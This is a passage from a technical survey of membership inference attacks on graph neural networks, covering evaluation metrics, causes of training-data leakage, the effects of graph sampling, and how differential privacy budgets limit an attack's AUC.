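They also found the problem in real attacks. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset and attacked it with a simple threshold on the loss, classifying pictures with a low loss as members. The attack was right about 60% of the time overall. But of the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, which should have been the most likely members, only 48% were members. The 1% with the highest losses were all non-members, as the attack predicted.

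Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%, together with the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which enlarge the bottom left corner. They argue that nobody would act on an attack that wrongly accuses more than half of all non-members, although that part of the curve contributes more than half of the AUC. The choice of measure can change which attack looks best, as three of their results on CIFAR-10 show:

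| Attack | Balanced accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the loss | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Attack aimed only at the most unusual pictures | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The second attack makes confident predictions for only a tenth of the pictures, so it performs poorly on average. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it still identifies some members of the training set, while the loss threshold identifies none.

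Later work has largely adopted this recommendation. *LeakBoost* (2026), for example, uses the TPR at low FPR as a main measure and the full AUC as a supplement. *ImpMIA* (2025) describes an attack called GradNorm that failed at low FPR, though its AUC looked competitive, only because the non-members in that test had low confidence.

Lassila and colleagues report both AUC and TPR at low FPRs for attacks on GNNs. In one of their results, for a GCN trained on PubMed, the AUC was 0.619, and the TPR was 4.56% at a 1% FPR and 0.38% at a 0.1% FPR. Guessing would give TPRs of 1% and 0.1%, so the attack found roughly four times as many members as guessing would.

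### What the AUC is still good for

Measuring the TPR at a low FPR requires many non-members. In an experiment on Cora with 677 non-members, a single false accusation gives an FPR of 0.15%, so the experiment can measure the TPR at 0.1% FPR only by allowing no false accusations. Even at 1% FPR, the threshold depends on the scores of the six or seven highest-ranked non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025) recommends reporting the TPR at 0.1% and 1% FPR alongside the AUC, but only if the test set is large enough.

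*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that the records LiRA flags at an extremely low false positive rate change considerably from run to run, while the ranking of records by likelihood ratio is more stable.

Even at a low FPR, the TPR is an average over records, so it can hide a high risk to one of them. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, cite an experiment in which the average TPR at a 0.1% FPR was 4%, but the TPR for one record was 99.9%. To measure the risk to a single record, a researcher has to train many models with it and many without it, then test how well the attack distinguishes the two groups. Jälkö and colleagues also show that applying one threshold to everyone produces different FPRs for different people, so an overall FPR of 0.1% doesn't mean that each non-member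 has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly classified as a member.

Measuring each record separately introduces its own bias. The shadow models usually train on random halves of the same dataset, so their outputs vary less than they would with fresh data each time. Under the approximation that Jälkö and colleagues use, this halves the variance, so a record with a true AUC of 0.60 would appear to have an AUC of 0.64, while a true AUC of 0.50 would stay the same.

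The AUC needs fewer nodes than the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate because it uses every pair of a member and a non-member. It is also better at detecting weak leakage that affects every member. Suppose both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and members score a quarter of a standard deviation higher on average. The AUC is then 0.57, which is more than five standard errors above chance with 1,000 nodes in each group. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the same attack would find two or three of the 1,000 members and random guessing would find one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

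## Why can the attack succeed against an unprotected model?

An attack can beat guessing only if the model's posteriors for members tend to differ from those for non-members. Ordinary training creates this difference because each step raises the probability that the model gives to the correct labels of the training nodes, but raises it for other nodes only if they resemble the training nodes.

One training step on the toy model shows this. If A did pass the infection on, the model's probability of 0.73 for "passed it on", computed with the training edges, is 0.27 too low. Training increases the weight by the step size of 0.1 times this error times A's average of 4, which takes it from 1 to about 1.11. A's probability then rises to 0.81, while D's probability for the same class, when the query includes the edge to A, rises only from 0.12 to 0.13.

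The toy model has a single weight, so it can't fit A without applying the same rule to everyone. A GNN for Cora with 64 units in its first layer has about 92,000 weights in that layer alone. With that many weights, the model can raise the probability it assigns to one training paper's label by using a combination of words that few other papers share. This doesn't raise the probabilities for papers outside the training graph.

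After many such steps, the posteriors of a member and a non-member might look like this, if the first of three classes is correct for both:

| Node | Posterior | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Member | 0.94 / 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Non-member | 0.62 / 0.30 / 0.08 | 0.48 |

Suppose that 70% of the shadow model's nodes with a top probability near 0.94 were members, but only 35% of those near 0.62 were. A well-trained attack model would then give these two nodes membership scores of about 0.70 and 0.35, ranking them correctly. It would still be wrong about many other nodes, since 30% of the shadow nodes near 0.94 were non-members.

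### Overfitting and its limits as an explanation

A model overfits when it fits its training data much better than new data. The usual measure is the generalisation gap, which is the model's accuracy on training nodes minus its accuracy on unseen nodes. He et al. found that their attacks were more accurate against models with a larger gap. For GraphSAGE with 2-hop queries, the gap was 0.164 on LastFM and 0.261 on CiteSeer, and the attack's accuracy was 0.637 and 0.700 respectively. The two datasets also differ in their features, classes and density, so the gap may not be the only cause.

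An attacker who knows the true labels needs only a gap between training and test accuracy. Calling every correctly classified node a member gives a TPR equal to the training accuracy and an FPR equal to the test accuracy, so the membership advantage equals the gap. On CiteSeer, this rule would be right about 63% of the time. The attack by He and colleagues did better without using the labels, so the posteriors must reveal more than whether the prediction is correct.

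Olatunji and colleagues tested the link by deliberately overfitting four models on Flickr. The attack became less successful against GCN, GraphSAGE and SGC (a GCN without the non-linear function), but more successful against GAT. The last column of the table shows the attack's advantage, calculated from its precision and recall by assuming equal numbers of members and non-members.

| Overfitted model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | Attack precision | Attack recall | Implied advantage |
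|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| SGC | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| GAT | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.46 |

The attack did worst against the model with the largest gap and best against the one with the smallest. Olatunji and colleagues explain that the overfitted GCN and SGC were also overconfident about non-members, giving most members and non-members a top probability above 0.8. An attack that relies on confidence then has difficulty telling them apart. This doesn't explain the result for GraphSAGE, which was confident about fewer non-members but was the hardest to attack.

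The overfitted GCN was not private. An attacker with the true labels could have used the simple rule above to get an advantage of 0.57, about twice what the attack achieved. The attack had no labels, so it couldn't tell whether the GCN's confident predictions were correct. The GCN is also an odd example of overfitting, because its test accuracy of 13% is slightly worse than picking one of Flickr's seven classes at random.

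Overfitting also differs from memorisation, which concerns individual nodes. A model can memorise a few unusual nodes and still classify new ones well. *Memorization in Graph Neural Networks* (Jamadandi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines a node's memorisation score as the probability that a model trained on the node classifies it correctly, minus the probability that a model trained without it does. A node counts as memorised if its score exceeds 0.5.

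Memorisation depended strongly on homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to share a label, in experiments that varied it across synthetic versions of Cora. LiRA had an AUC of 0.936 against the model trained on a graph where neighbours never shared a label, and 0.538 where they always did. When a node's neighbours share its label, their features help the model predict it. When they don't, averaging over their features is misleading, and the model reduces its training loss by memorising individual labels.

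### What the graph contributes

Olatunji and colleagues argue that the main cause of leakage in GNNs is the structural information the model encodes, rather than overfitting. Part of their evidence is that on Flickr, their attack usually classified a node and its neighbours the same way. The attack model receives one posterior at a time and no edges, so neighbours' posteriors must be similar. Message passing makes this likely, since if nodes A and B are neighbours, the averages for both include A's and B's features.

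Similar posteriors among neighbouring nodes help the attack only when those nodes also share the same membership status. Against GraphSAGE, the attack often identified a member correctly but then labelled its non-member neighbours as members too. Against GAT, it more often missed members.

GNN architectures differ in how they combine information from a node's neighbours. GCN and SGC weight each edge by a fixed formula, while GAT learns the weights. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own features separate from the average of its neighbours, and usually samples a few neighbours instead of using all of them. Olatunji and colleagues found GAT the most robust in their experiments. The attack performed 9% worse against GAT than against GCN on Cora, and 32% worse on Flickr. On a graph of Reddit posts, where the average training node had about 70 edges, the attack reached a precision of 0.81 against GCN, but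 the attack's AUC was close to 0.5 against GAT and GraphSAGE. Olatunji and colleagues suggest that GAT's learned weights encode a distorted version of the graph.

Khosla's results don't support this ranking. When half of Cora's nodes were sampled at random and the attacker used the training edges, the membership advantage was 0.27 for GCN, 0.46 for GAT and 0.48 for GraphSAGE. Neighbour sampling may explain the difference for GraphSAGE, because Khosla's version used every neighbour. In Olatunji and colleagues' experiments on Cora and Flickr, the attack's AUC was lower with five sampled neighbours in each layer than with 25 in the first and 10 in the second. Neighbour sampling does not explain the disagreement about GAT.

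The number of features may matter too. CiteSeer, Cora and PubMed have similar average degrees (edges per node), but Olatunji and colleagues found CiteSeer the easiest to attack and PubMed the hardest. CiteSeer has 3,703 features, Cora has 1,433 and PubMed has 500, and each extra feature adds weights that can store details of the training nodes. A first layer with 64 units would have about 395 weights per training node for CiteSeer, 146 for Cora and 7 for PubMed.

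PubMed's figure is so low partly because its training graph was about seven times larger. PubMed also has only three classes, so each posterior gives the attack model fewer numbers to use. Olatunji and colleagues give this as another reason for its resistance. Three datasets are too few to separate these effects, but the number of classes can't explain the full ranking, since CiteSeer has one class fewer than Cora and was still more vulnerable.

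### Which nodes are most exposed

An average over all nodes hides large differences between them. He and colleagues grouped nodes by three properties and calculated the attack's AUC within each group. Density is the share of possible edges that exist in a node's 2-hop neighbourhood, and feature similarity compares a node's features with those of the other nodes there. These results are for GraphSAGE:

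| Property | Dataset and query | AUC, lowest group | AUC, highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | Cora, 0-hop | 0.849 | 0.775 |
| Density | Cora-full, 0-hop | 0.799 | 0.867 |
| Feature similarity | CiteSeer, 2-hop | 0.657 | 0.829 |

Each degree group contains a quarter of the nodes. For the other two properties, the lowest group has values below 0.25 and the highest has values above 0.75. Each degree group on Cora has only about 340 nodes, so the difference of 0.074 is a little over two standard errors.

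He and colleagues attribute the effect of degree to dilution. If a GNN averages a node's features with those of its neighbours, the node's own features have a weight of 1/4 when it has three neighbours but only 1/31 when it has thirty. Degree may matter for a second reason in 0-hop queries, which contain no edges. Such a query is close to the input the model trained on if the node has few neighbours, but very different if it has many.

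An experiment with extra edges supports the dilution explanation. When He and colleagues added 20 times as many random edges as CiteSeer's training graph already had, the combined attack's accuracy fell from 0.801 to 0.660. The model also became less useful. On LastFM, the same change lowered the attack's accuracy from 0.687 to 0.584 and the model's own accuracy from 0.819 to 0.733.

Higher density raises the risk, even though more edges lower it. Both can be true because density depends on whether a node's neighbours also have edges to one another. He and colleagues argue that a node in a dense neighbourhood takes part in more of the averaging during training, so the model memorises more about it.

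A small calculation suggests that dense connections concentrate a node's influence on a few nodes that train together, without increasing its total influence. Suppose a node has three neighbours and the model applies two rounds of simple averaging. If the four nodes are all connected to each other and to no others, the node's features have a weight of 1/4 in each of the four outputs. If each neighbour instead has two other neighbours of its own, which also have three edges each, the node's features still have a weight of 1/4 in its own output, but only 1/8 in each neighbour's and 1/16 in those of the six nodes beyond. The weights add up to 1 in both cases.

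The two findings may also overlap. Two nodes joined by an edge have the maximum density of 1, while a node and ten neighbours that aren't connected to one another have a density of 0.18. Many of the nodes in the densest group probably have few neighbours. He and colleagues report the effects separately, so their figures don't show how much density matters among nodes of equal degree.

Feature similarity is harder to interpret. He and colleagues found that nodes were more exposed if their features resembled those of their neighbours, whereas Jamadandi and colleagues found that models memorise nodes whose labels often differ from those of the training nodes with the most similar features. On Cora, an average of 80% of these similar nodes had a different label from the memorised node, compared with 58% for nodes that weren't memorised. These findings are compatible because a paper can use the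 same words as the papers it cites but belong to a different subject.

Jamadandi and colleagues also added edges between nodes with similar features and retrained the models. LiRA's AUC fell on all the synthetic graphs, and by more than 20% on the one where neighbours had never shared a label. They attribute this to higher homophily, although the extra edges also raised the nodes' degrees, which may also have lowered the AUC.

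### How sampling and edge access change the risk

Khosla's 2026 experiments vary the graph, using Cora, PubMed and Chameleon. Chameleon is a network of 2,277 Wikipedia articles in which, on average, only a quarter of an article's neighbours share its label. For each dataset, Khosla drew training graphs with 10% or 50% of the nodes, either at random or by snowball sampling. The snowball samples started from ten nodes per class and added at most three neighbours of each node at a time.

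At query time, the attacker supplied all edges, no edges, or only the edges that join two members or two non-members. With a GCN trained on half of Cora, removing all the edges changed the posterior substantially (a Kullback–Leibler divergence above 0.5) for 29% of nodes after random sampling and 36% after snowball sampling. A divergence of 0.5 is roughly the difference between posteriors of 0.95 / 0.05 and 0.50 / 0.50.

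The tables show the average membership advantage when the attack model trained on the true membership of 10% of the nodes. The first is for training graphs with half of the nodes:

| Dataset | GNN | Random: within groups | Random: all | Random: none | Snowball: within groups | Snowball: all | Snowball: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
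| Cora | GraphSAGE | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Cora | GAT | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Chameleon | GCN | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Chameleon | GraphSAGE | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Chameleon | GAT | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| PubMed | GCN | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| PubMed | GraphSAGE | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
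| PubMed | GAT | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

With a tenth of the nodes, most of the advantages are larger:

| Dataset | GNN | Random: within groups | Random: all | Random: none | Snowball: within groups | Snowball: all | Snowball: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Cora | GraphSAGE | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
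| Cora | GAT | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Chameleon | GCN | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Chameleon | GraphSAGE | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Chameleon | GAT | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| PubMed | GCN | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| PubMed | GraphSAGE | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| PubMed | GAT | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

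Supplying only the edges within groups reproduces a member's training input, and it gave the strongest attack in 34 of the 36 comparisons. Adding the edges between groups sharply weakened most attacks on GCN and GAT. GraphSAGE was often less sensitive to these added edges, which Khosla attributes to the model processing a node's own features separately.

The results for small random samples need careful interpretation. When a tenth of Cora's nodes form the training graph, members keep 0.32 edges each on average, while non-members keep about 3.5 edges to other non-members. Some of the 0.76 for GCN may therefore come from distinguishing sparse queries from dense ones. At least two-thirds of the members also had no edges in training, so querying them without edges matched their training input, which helps to explain the 0.63. When half of the nodes are chosen at random, both groups keep about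 two edges per node, so the comparison is fairer.

Even in that fairer comparison, the generalisation gap is a poor guide to the advantage. The gaps below are differences between Khosla's training and test accuracies, for training graphs with half of the nodes:

| Model and training sample | Edges supplied | Gap | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE, Cora, random | Within groups | 0.22 | 0.48 |
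| GraphSAGE, Cora, random | All | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| GraphSAGE, Cora, random | None | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| GCN, PubMed, snowball | Within groups | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| GCN, PubMed, snowball | All | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| GCN, PubMed, snowball | None | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Without edges, the attack on GraphSAGE did about as well as calling every correctly classified node a member. With the edges within groups, the attack's advantage more than doubled, although the gap between training and test accuracy was almost the same. For the GCN on PubMed, the advantage was about six times larger with all edges than with none, with the same accuracy gap. Khosla concludes that the gap alone can't account for the leakage.

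The GCN result on PubMed may be partly due to snowball sampling, which favours nodes with many edges. A GCN's sum over neighbours tends to grow with a node's degree, so its posteriors can reveal the degree when the query includes all edges. GraphSAGE and GAT take averages, which don't grow with degree, and the attack's advantage against each was only 0.07 in the same setting. If this explanation is right, the attack exploits differences in how likely nodes were to be sampled, as well as what the model learned from them.

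Snowball sampling gave the attack a higher advantage than random sampling in 24 of 27 comparisons when half of the nodes were sampled, but in only 17 of 27 when a tenth were. Khosla says snowball sampling probably helps the attack because the sample covers only some regions of the graph, so the model trains repeatedly on similar neighbourhoods and behaves differently elsewhere.

Khosla also trained attack models on the membership of 20%, 50% and 80% of the nodes, and the advantage tended to rise with that share. Part of the rise is an artefact of testing on fewer nodes, because the largest advantage from guessing grows as the test set shrinks. For the GCN trained on a random half of PubMed and queried with all edges, the advantage rose from 0.008 to 0.020. Guessing would average about 0.009 and 0.020 on test sets of the same sizes, so neither figure is a sign of leakage.

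The effect of snowball sampling also depends on the dataset. Yıldırım and Khosla trained 1,000 shadow models for each of their configurations and found that snowball sampling made membership less private on Cora but slightly more private on CiteSeer. Their measure includes each node's prior chance of selection, and in most configurations the nodes most exposed by the output seemed to have a low prior chance. An attacker may therefore remain unsure about these nodes even after seeing the output.

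## What does a privacy budget promise, and what AUC does it allow?

Attacks on unprotected GNNs have had AUCs from 0.50 to above 0.9. Differential privacy (DP) sets an upper limit on AUC in advance, and the limit holds for every attack, including those not yet invented. DP requires randomness in training, so that the same data can produce many different models, and it limits how much one unit of data can change the probabilities of those models.

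### The definition

Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one unit of data. They are called neighbouring datasets. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

D and D′ can be swapped, so the limit applies in both directions. The privacy budget, ε, sets the size of the allowed shift, and an infinite ε gives no protection. With ε = 1, e^ε is 2.72, so if training on D′ has a 10% chance of producing a model in S, training on D has at most a 27.2% chance, ignoring δ. With ε = 0 and δ = 0, both datasets produce every model with the same probability, so the model carries no information about the unit that differs.

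The other parameter, δ, is a small additive slack, which *GAP* (Sajadmanesh, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2022) informally describes as a failure probability. Suppose a procedure publishes each person's record with probability 0.001 and releases nothing else. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, but in a dataset of 1,000 people it exposes one person on average. Researchers therefore usually choose a δ smaller than one divided by the number of records. A common value is 10⁻⁵.

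The probabilities in the definition come only from the randomness in training, while the two datasets stay fixed. DP is therefore a property of the training procedure, and inspecting one finished model cannot prove that training satisfied it.

The same limit applies to anything an attacker computes from the model, provided that the computation doesn't use the private data again. Sajadmanesh and colleagues point out that GNNs can violate this condition because they need a graph for prediction as well as training. The posterior depends on the private data only through the model's weights if the attacker supplies the edges with the query. But if the server looks up a person's contacts in the private graph, the posterior can reveal something about those contacts that a training guarantee doesn't cover.

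### One edge or one node

For graphs, the definition of differential privacy (DP) must also specify the unit of data being protected. Sajadmanesh and colleagues define two versions. Under edge-level DP, two graphs are neighbours if removing a single edge from one produces the other. Under node-level DP, they are neighbours if removing a single node from one, along with its features, label and all its edges, produces the other.

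The training graph in the toy example contained A, B and C, with the edges A–B and A–C. Removing the edge A–B gives an edge-level neighbour that still contains all three people. Removing A gives a node-level neighbour that contains only B and C. Only the node-level neighbour differs from the training graph in A's membership, so node-level DP limits node-membership inference and edge-level DP does not.

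A model can satisfy edge-level DP and still memorise every person in its training set. For example, a classifier trained only on people's features, without the edges, satisfies edge-level DP with ε = 0, because removing an edge changes nothing in its training.

Edge-level DP is the right choice when the edges are what needs protecting. In *Privacy-preserving design of graph neural networks with applications to vertical federated learning*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) consider two institutions that train a GNN together. One holds a network of transactions and the other holds the labels. Both know which nodes are in the training set, so the protection covers only who transacted with whom. Wu and colleagues call this "edge membership", which readers could easily mistake for node membership.

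A small edge-level budget can't replace a node-level one either. If a person has ten edges, an edge-level ε of 0.5 with δ = 0 becomes an ε of up to 5 for all ten edges together, and the person's features and label may still have no protection. Sajadmanesh and colleagues describe node-level DP as stronger but harder to achieve, because the randomness has to hide much larger differences between graphs. From here on, ε refers to node-level DP unless otherwise stated.

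### From the budget to a limit on every attack

Suppose an attacker knows everyone's data and the training procedure, but not whether A was in the training graph. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, call this a strong adversary. Whatever method the attacker uses, they will answer "member" for some trained models and "non-member" for the rest.

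Let S be the set of models that lead to "member", let D be the graph with A and let D′ be the graph without A. The probability of S under D is then the attack's true positive rate, and its probability under D′ is the false positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The definition also applies to the models that lead to "non-member", with the two graphs exchanged. This gives the mirror-image limit on the other kind of error:

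1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ

The first inequality prevents an attack from having a high TPR at a very low FPR, and the second prevents it from correctly identifying many non-members while missing very few members. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) proved the converse, that a procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if every attack on every pair of neighbouring datasets respects both limits. A privacy budget is therefore equivalent to a pair of limits on an attacker's error rates.

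*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) replaces the two numbers ε and δ with a curve that shows the lowest rate of missed members any attack can achieve at each false positive rate. Subtracting this curve from 1 gives the highest ROC curve the procedure allows.

### The area under the two lines

When δ = 0, the two limits are straight lines on the ROC plot. One rises from the bottom left corner with a slope of e^ε, and the other ends in the top right corner with a slope of e^−ε. No attack's ROC curve can rise above either line. The lines cross where the FPR is 1/(1 + e^ε) and the TPR is e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

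For ε = 1, the lines cross at an FPR of 0.269 and a TPR of 0.731. The triangle to the left of the crossing has an area of 0.269 × 0.731 / 2 = 0.098, and the trapezium to the right has an area of 0.731 × (0.731 + 1) / 2 = 0.633. The total area under the lines is 0.731, equal to the TPR at the crossing.

This is no coincidence. If c stands for e^ε/(1 + e^ε), the crossing is at an FPR of 1 − c and a TPR of c, and the area is (1 − c)c/2 + c(c + 1)/2 = c. So for any attack,

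AUC ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

An attacker can reverse any ranking, so the AUC also can't fall below one minus this ceiling. The largest membership advantage, 2c − 1, occurs at the crossing.

| ε (with δ = 0) | AUC ceiling | Largest advantage | Highest TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.050 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.462 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.762 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.964 | 54.6% |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.9993 | 99.97% |

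A δ of 10⁻⁵ would raise these AUC ceilings by less than 0.00001.

The guarantee alone keeps every attack close to random guessing at ε = 0.1, but it rules out almost nothing at ε = 8, where it would still allow an attack that finds 99.9% of members while mislabeling one non-member in a thousand. Guaranteeing an AUC of at most 0.52 would require an ε of about 0.08.

Randomised response reaches this ceiling, so no lower one could hold for every procedure with δ = 0. The data holder publishes one bit about a person's membership, which is true with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and false otherwise. An attacker who believes the bit gets exactly the ROC curve formed by the two lines. Nobody would train a GNN this way, but you can't tell from ε alone whether a procedure reveals this much or less.

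ε-DP also limits how confident an attacker can become that a particular person is a member. By Bayes' rule, the odds of membership after seeing the model's output are the prior odds times a likelihood ratio, which ε-DP keeps at or below e^ε. Lassila and colleagues derive the resulting limit on the probability of membership, which for even prior odds is again e^ε/(1 + e^ε). If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, the attacker's belief can rise from 1% to at most 2.7% with ε = 1, and to at most 97% with ε = 8.

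Older papers give looser limits on membership advantage, and some readers will meet those first. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, who introduced membership advantage, proved that it is at most e^ε − 1. This exceeds 1, and so limits nothing, once ε is above 0.69. *That which we call private* (2019) improved the limit to 1 − e^−ε for δ = 0, which is 0.63 at ε = 1. That proof uses only the steep line. By using both lines, Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, arrived at

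advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

This is 0.46 at ε = 1, and it agrees with the table when δ = 0. Capping the advantage at 0.46 would by itself allow an AUC of up to 0.86. DP lowers the ceiling to 0.73 because it restricts the ROC curve at every false positive rate, not only where the curve is furthest from the diagonal.

### A sharper limit when the noise is Gaussian

Most private training methods add noise from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. For these methods, the general ceiling on AUC is often far higher than any attack can reach.

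Suppose a health office publishes the total number of symptoms among the people in its training graph, plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Its form lists ten symptoms, so adding or removing one person changes the total by at most 10. This maximum is the sensitivity, Δ. An attacker who knows the answers of everyone except one target can subtract them from the published total. The remainder is the noise, plus the target's own symptom count if the target is in the graph.

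The attacker therefore has to tell apart two normal distributions with the same spread, whose means differ by at most Δ. Kaissis, Knolle and colleagues (2021), in *A unified interpretation of the Gaussian mechanism for differential privacy*, derive the best possible ROC curve and its area:

TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + Δ/σ)

AUC = Φ(Δ / (σ√2))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The √2 appears because the AUC compares two noisy values, one for a member and one for a non-member, and their difference has a standard deviation of σ√2.

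If σ is also 10, then Δ/σ = 1 and the AUC is at most 0.76, which is the limit for a person with all ten symptoms. The best attack would have an AUC of 0.66 for B, who reported six symptoms, and 0.56 for A, who reported two. The guarantee has to cover the most influential person who could appear in the data, so it understates the protection that most people get.

Dong and colleagues call the ratio Δ/σ μ, and give the exact δ that goes with each ε:

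δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε × Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

Solving this for μ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ gives ε = 4.38, which matches the rounded value of 4.4 in Kulynych and Honkela's conversion table. The AUC limit for this release is 0.76 when calculated from the noise, but the general ceiling of 0.988 applies when only the budget is known.

Both limits are correct. The noisy release satisfies the definition for infinitely many pairs of ε and δ, and each pair draws its own two lines on the ROC plot. The true limit lies below all of them. Reporting a single pair discards the rest, as the limits at a 10% false positive rate show:

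| ε | Matching δ when μ = 1 | Highest TPR at 10% FPR, from this pair alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.383 | 48.3% |
| 1 | 0.127 | 39.9% |
| 2 | 0.021 | 76.0% |
| 3 | 0.0015 | 95.5% |
| 4.38 | 0.00001 | 98.9% |

The true limit is 38.9%. The pair with ε = 1 comes within about a percentage point of it, but its δ of 0.127 looks too alarming to publish. The usual pair, with a tiny δ, is nearly useless at this point on the curve and is informative only about attacks with extremely low false positive rates.

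Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, found the same problem in a real image classifier with a reported budget of ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Judged from the budget alone, an attack with a 10% false positive rate could find up to 99.95% of members, but their analysis of the full curve lowered that limit to 61%. The training's privacy guarantee was almost exactly equivalent to that of one Gaussian release with μ = 1.57, which allows an AUC of at most 0.87.

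They also list the μ that corresponds to common budgets. Putting those values into the AUC formula gives a second set of ceilings:

| ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | μ | AUC limit, Gaussian noise | General AUC ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.881 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.982 |
| 8 | 1.67 | 0.88 | 0.9997 |

Even the tighter limit at ε = 8 allows an AUC of 0.88, which is higher than most scores researchers have reported for attacks on unprotected GNNs.

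Values of ε are comparable only at the same δ. Gomez and colleagues note that Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Researchers often set δ according to the size of the dataset, so the same ε reported for two different graphs may mean different levels of protection. Gomez and colleagues therefore argue for reporting μ instead.

The Gaussian column applies only to procedures whose full curve is known to be close to Gaussian. If a procedure is known only to satisfy one (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero, the general ceiling applies instead. Procedures with the same AUC limit can also give different protection. A procedure with ε = 1.15 and δ = 0 has the same AUC limit, 0.76, as a Gaussian noise procedure with μ = 1, but at a 0.1% false positive rate an attack could find at most 0.3% of members under the first and 1.8% under the second. Kulynych and Honkela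 suggest a conservative rule for converting between ε and μ, μ = ε/5, mainly because of such low-probability events.

### When the ceiling applies to an experiment

The definition of differential privacy compares two training runs, one with a node and one without it. An experiment typically trains one model and compares member nodes with non-member nodes. Using the definition to bound the attack's AUC in such an experiment requires an assumption about how the members were chosen.

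Yeom and colleagues assume that training records and non-members are drawn independently from the same distribution. Swapping a member with a non-member would therefore produce an equally probable arrangement.

The AUC ceiling can also be derived by swapping a member with a non-member. The AUC is the probability that the attack scores a member v above a non-member w. If the model is retrained with w in place of v, and training satisfies ε-DP for such a replacement, the probability that v outscores w falls by at most a factor of e^ε. Since w is now the member, v outscoring w is an error, which has probability 1 − AUC. Therefore AUC ≤ e^ε × (1 − AUC), which rearranges to AUC ≤ e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This limit applies to the average over many training runs, so a single model may exceed it by chance.

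The argument does not hold if a node's membership depends on the rest of the data. With snowball sampling, a person whose contacts are in the training graph is likely to be in it too, so whatever the model reveals about the contacts is also evidence about that person. DP limits only the effect of the person's own data. Humphries and colleagues proved their bound for independent records and showed that it fails for dependent ones. In the worst case, where all n training records are copies of one another, the definition guarantees only a factor of e^(nε).

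On a graph, even random sampling may not satisfy the assumption that members and non-members are interchangeable. Khosla proves that this assumption can fail when a node's input includes its neighbourhood in the training graph, because exchanging two nodes also changes the neighbourhoods of others. If the attacker's query contains edges that depend on which nodes were selected, the query itself can reveal membership, whatever the privacy budget.

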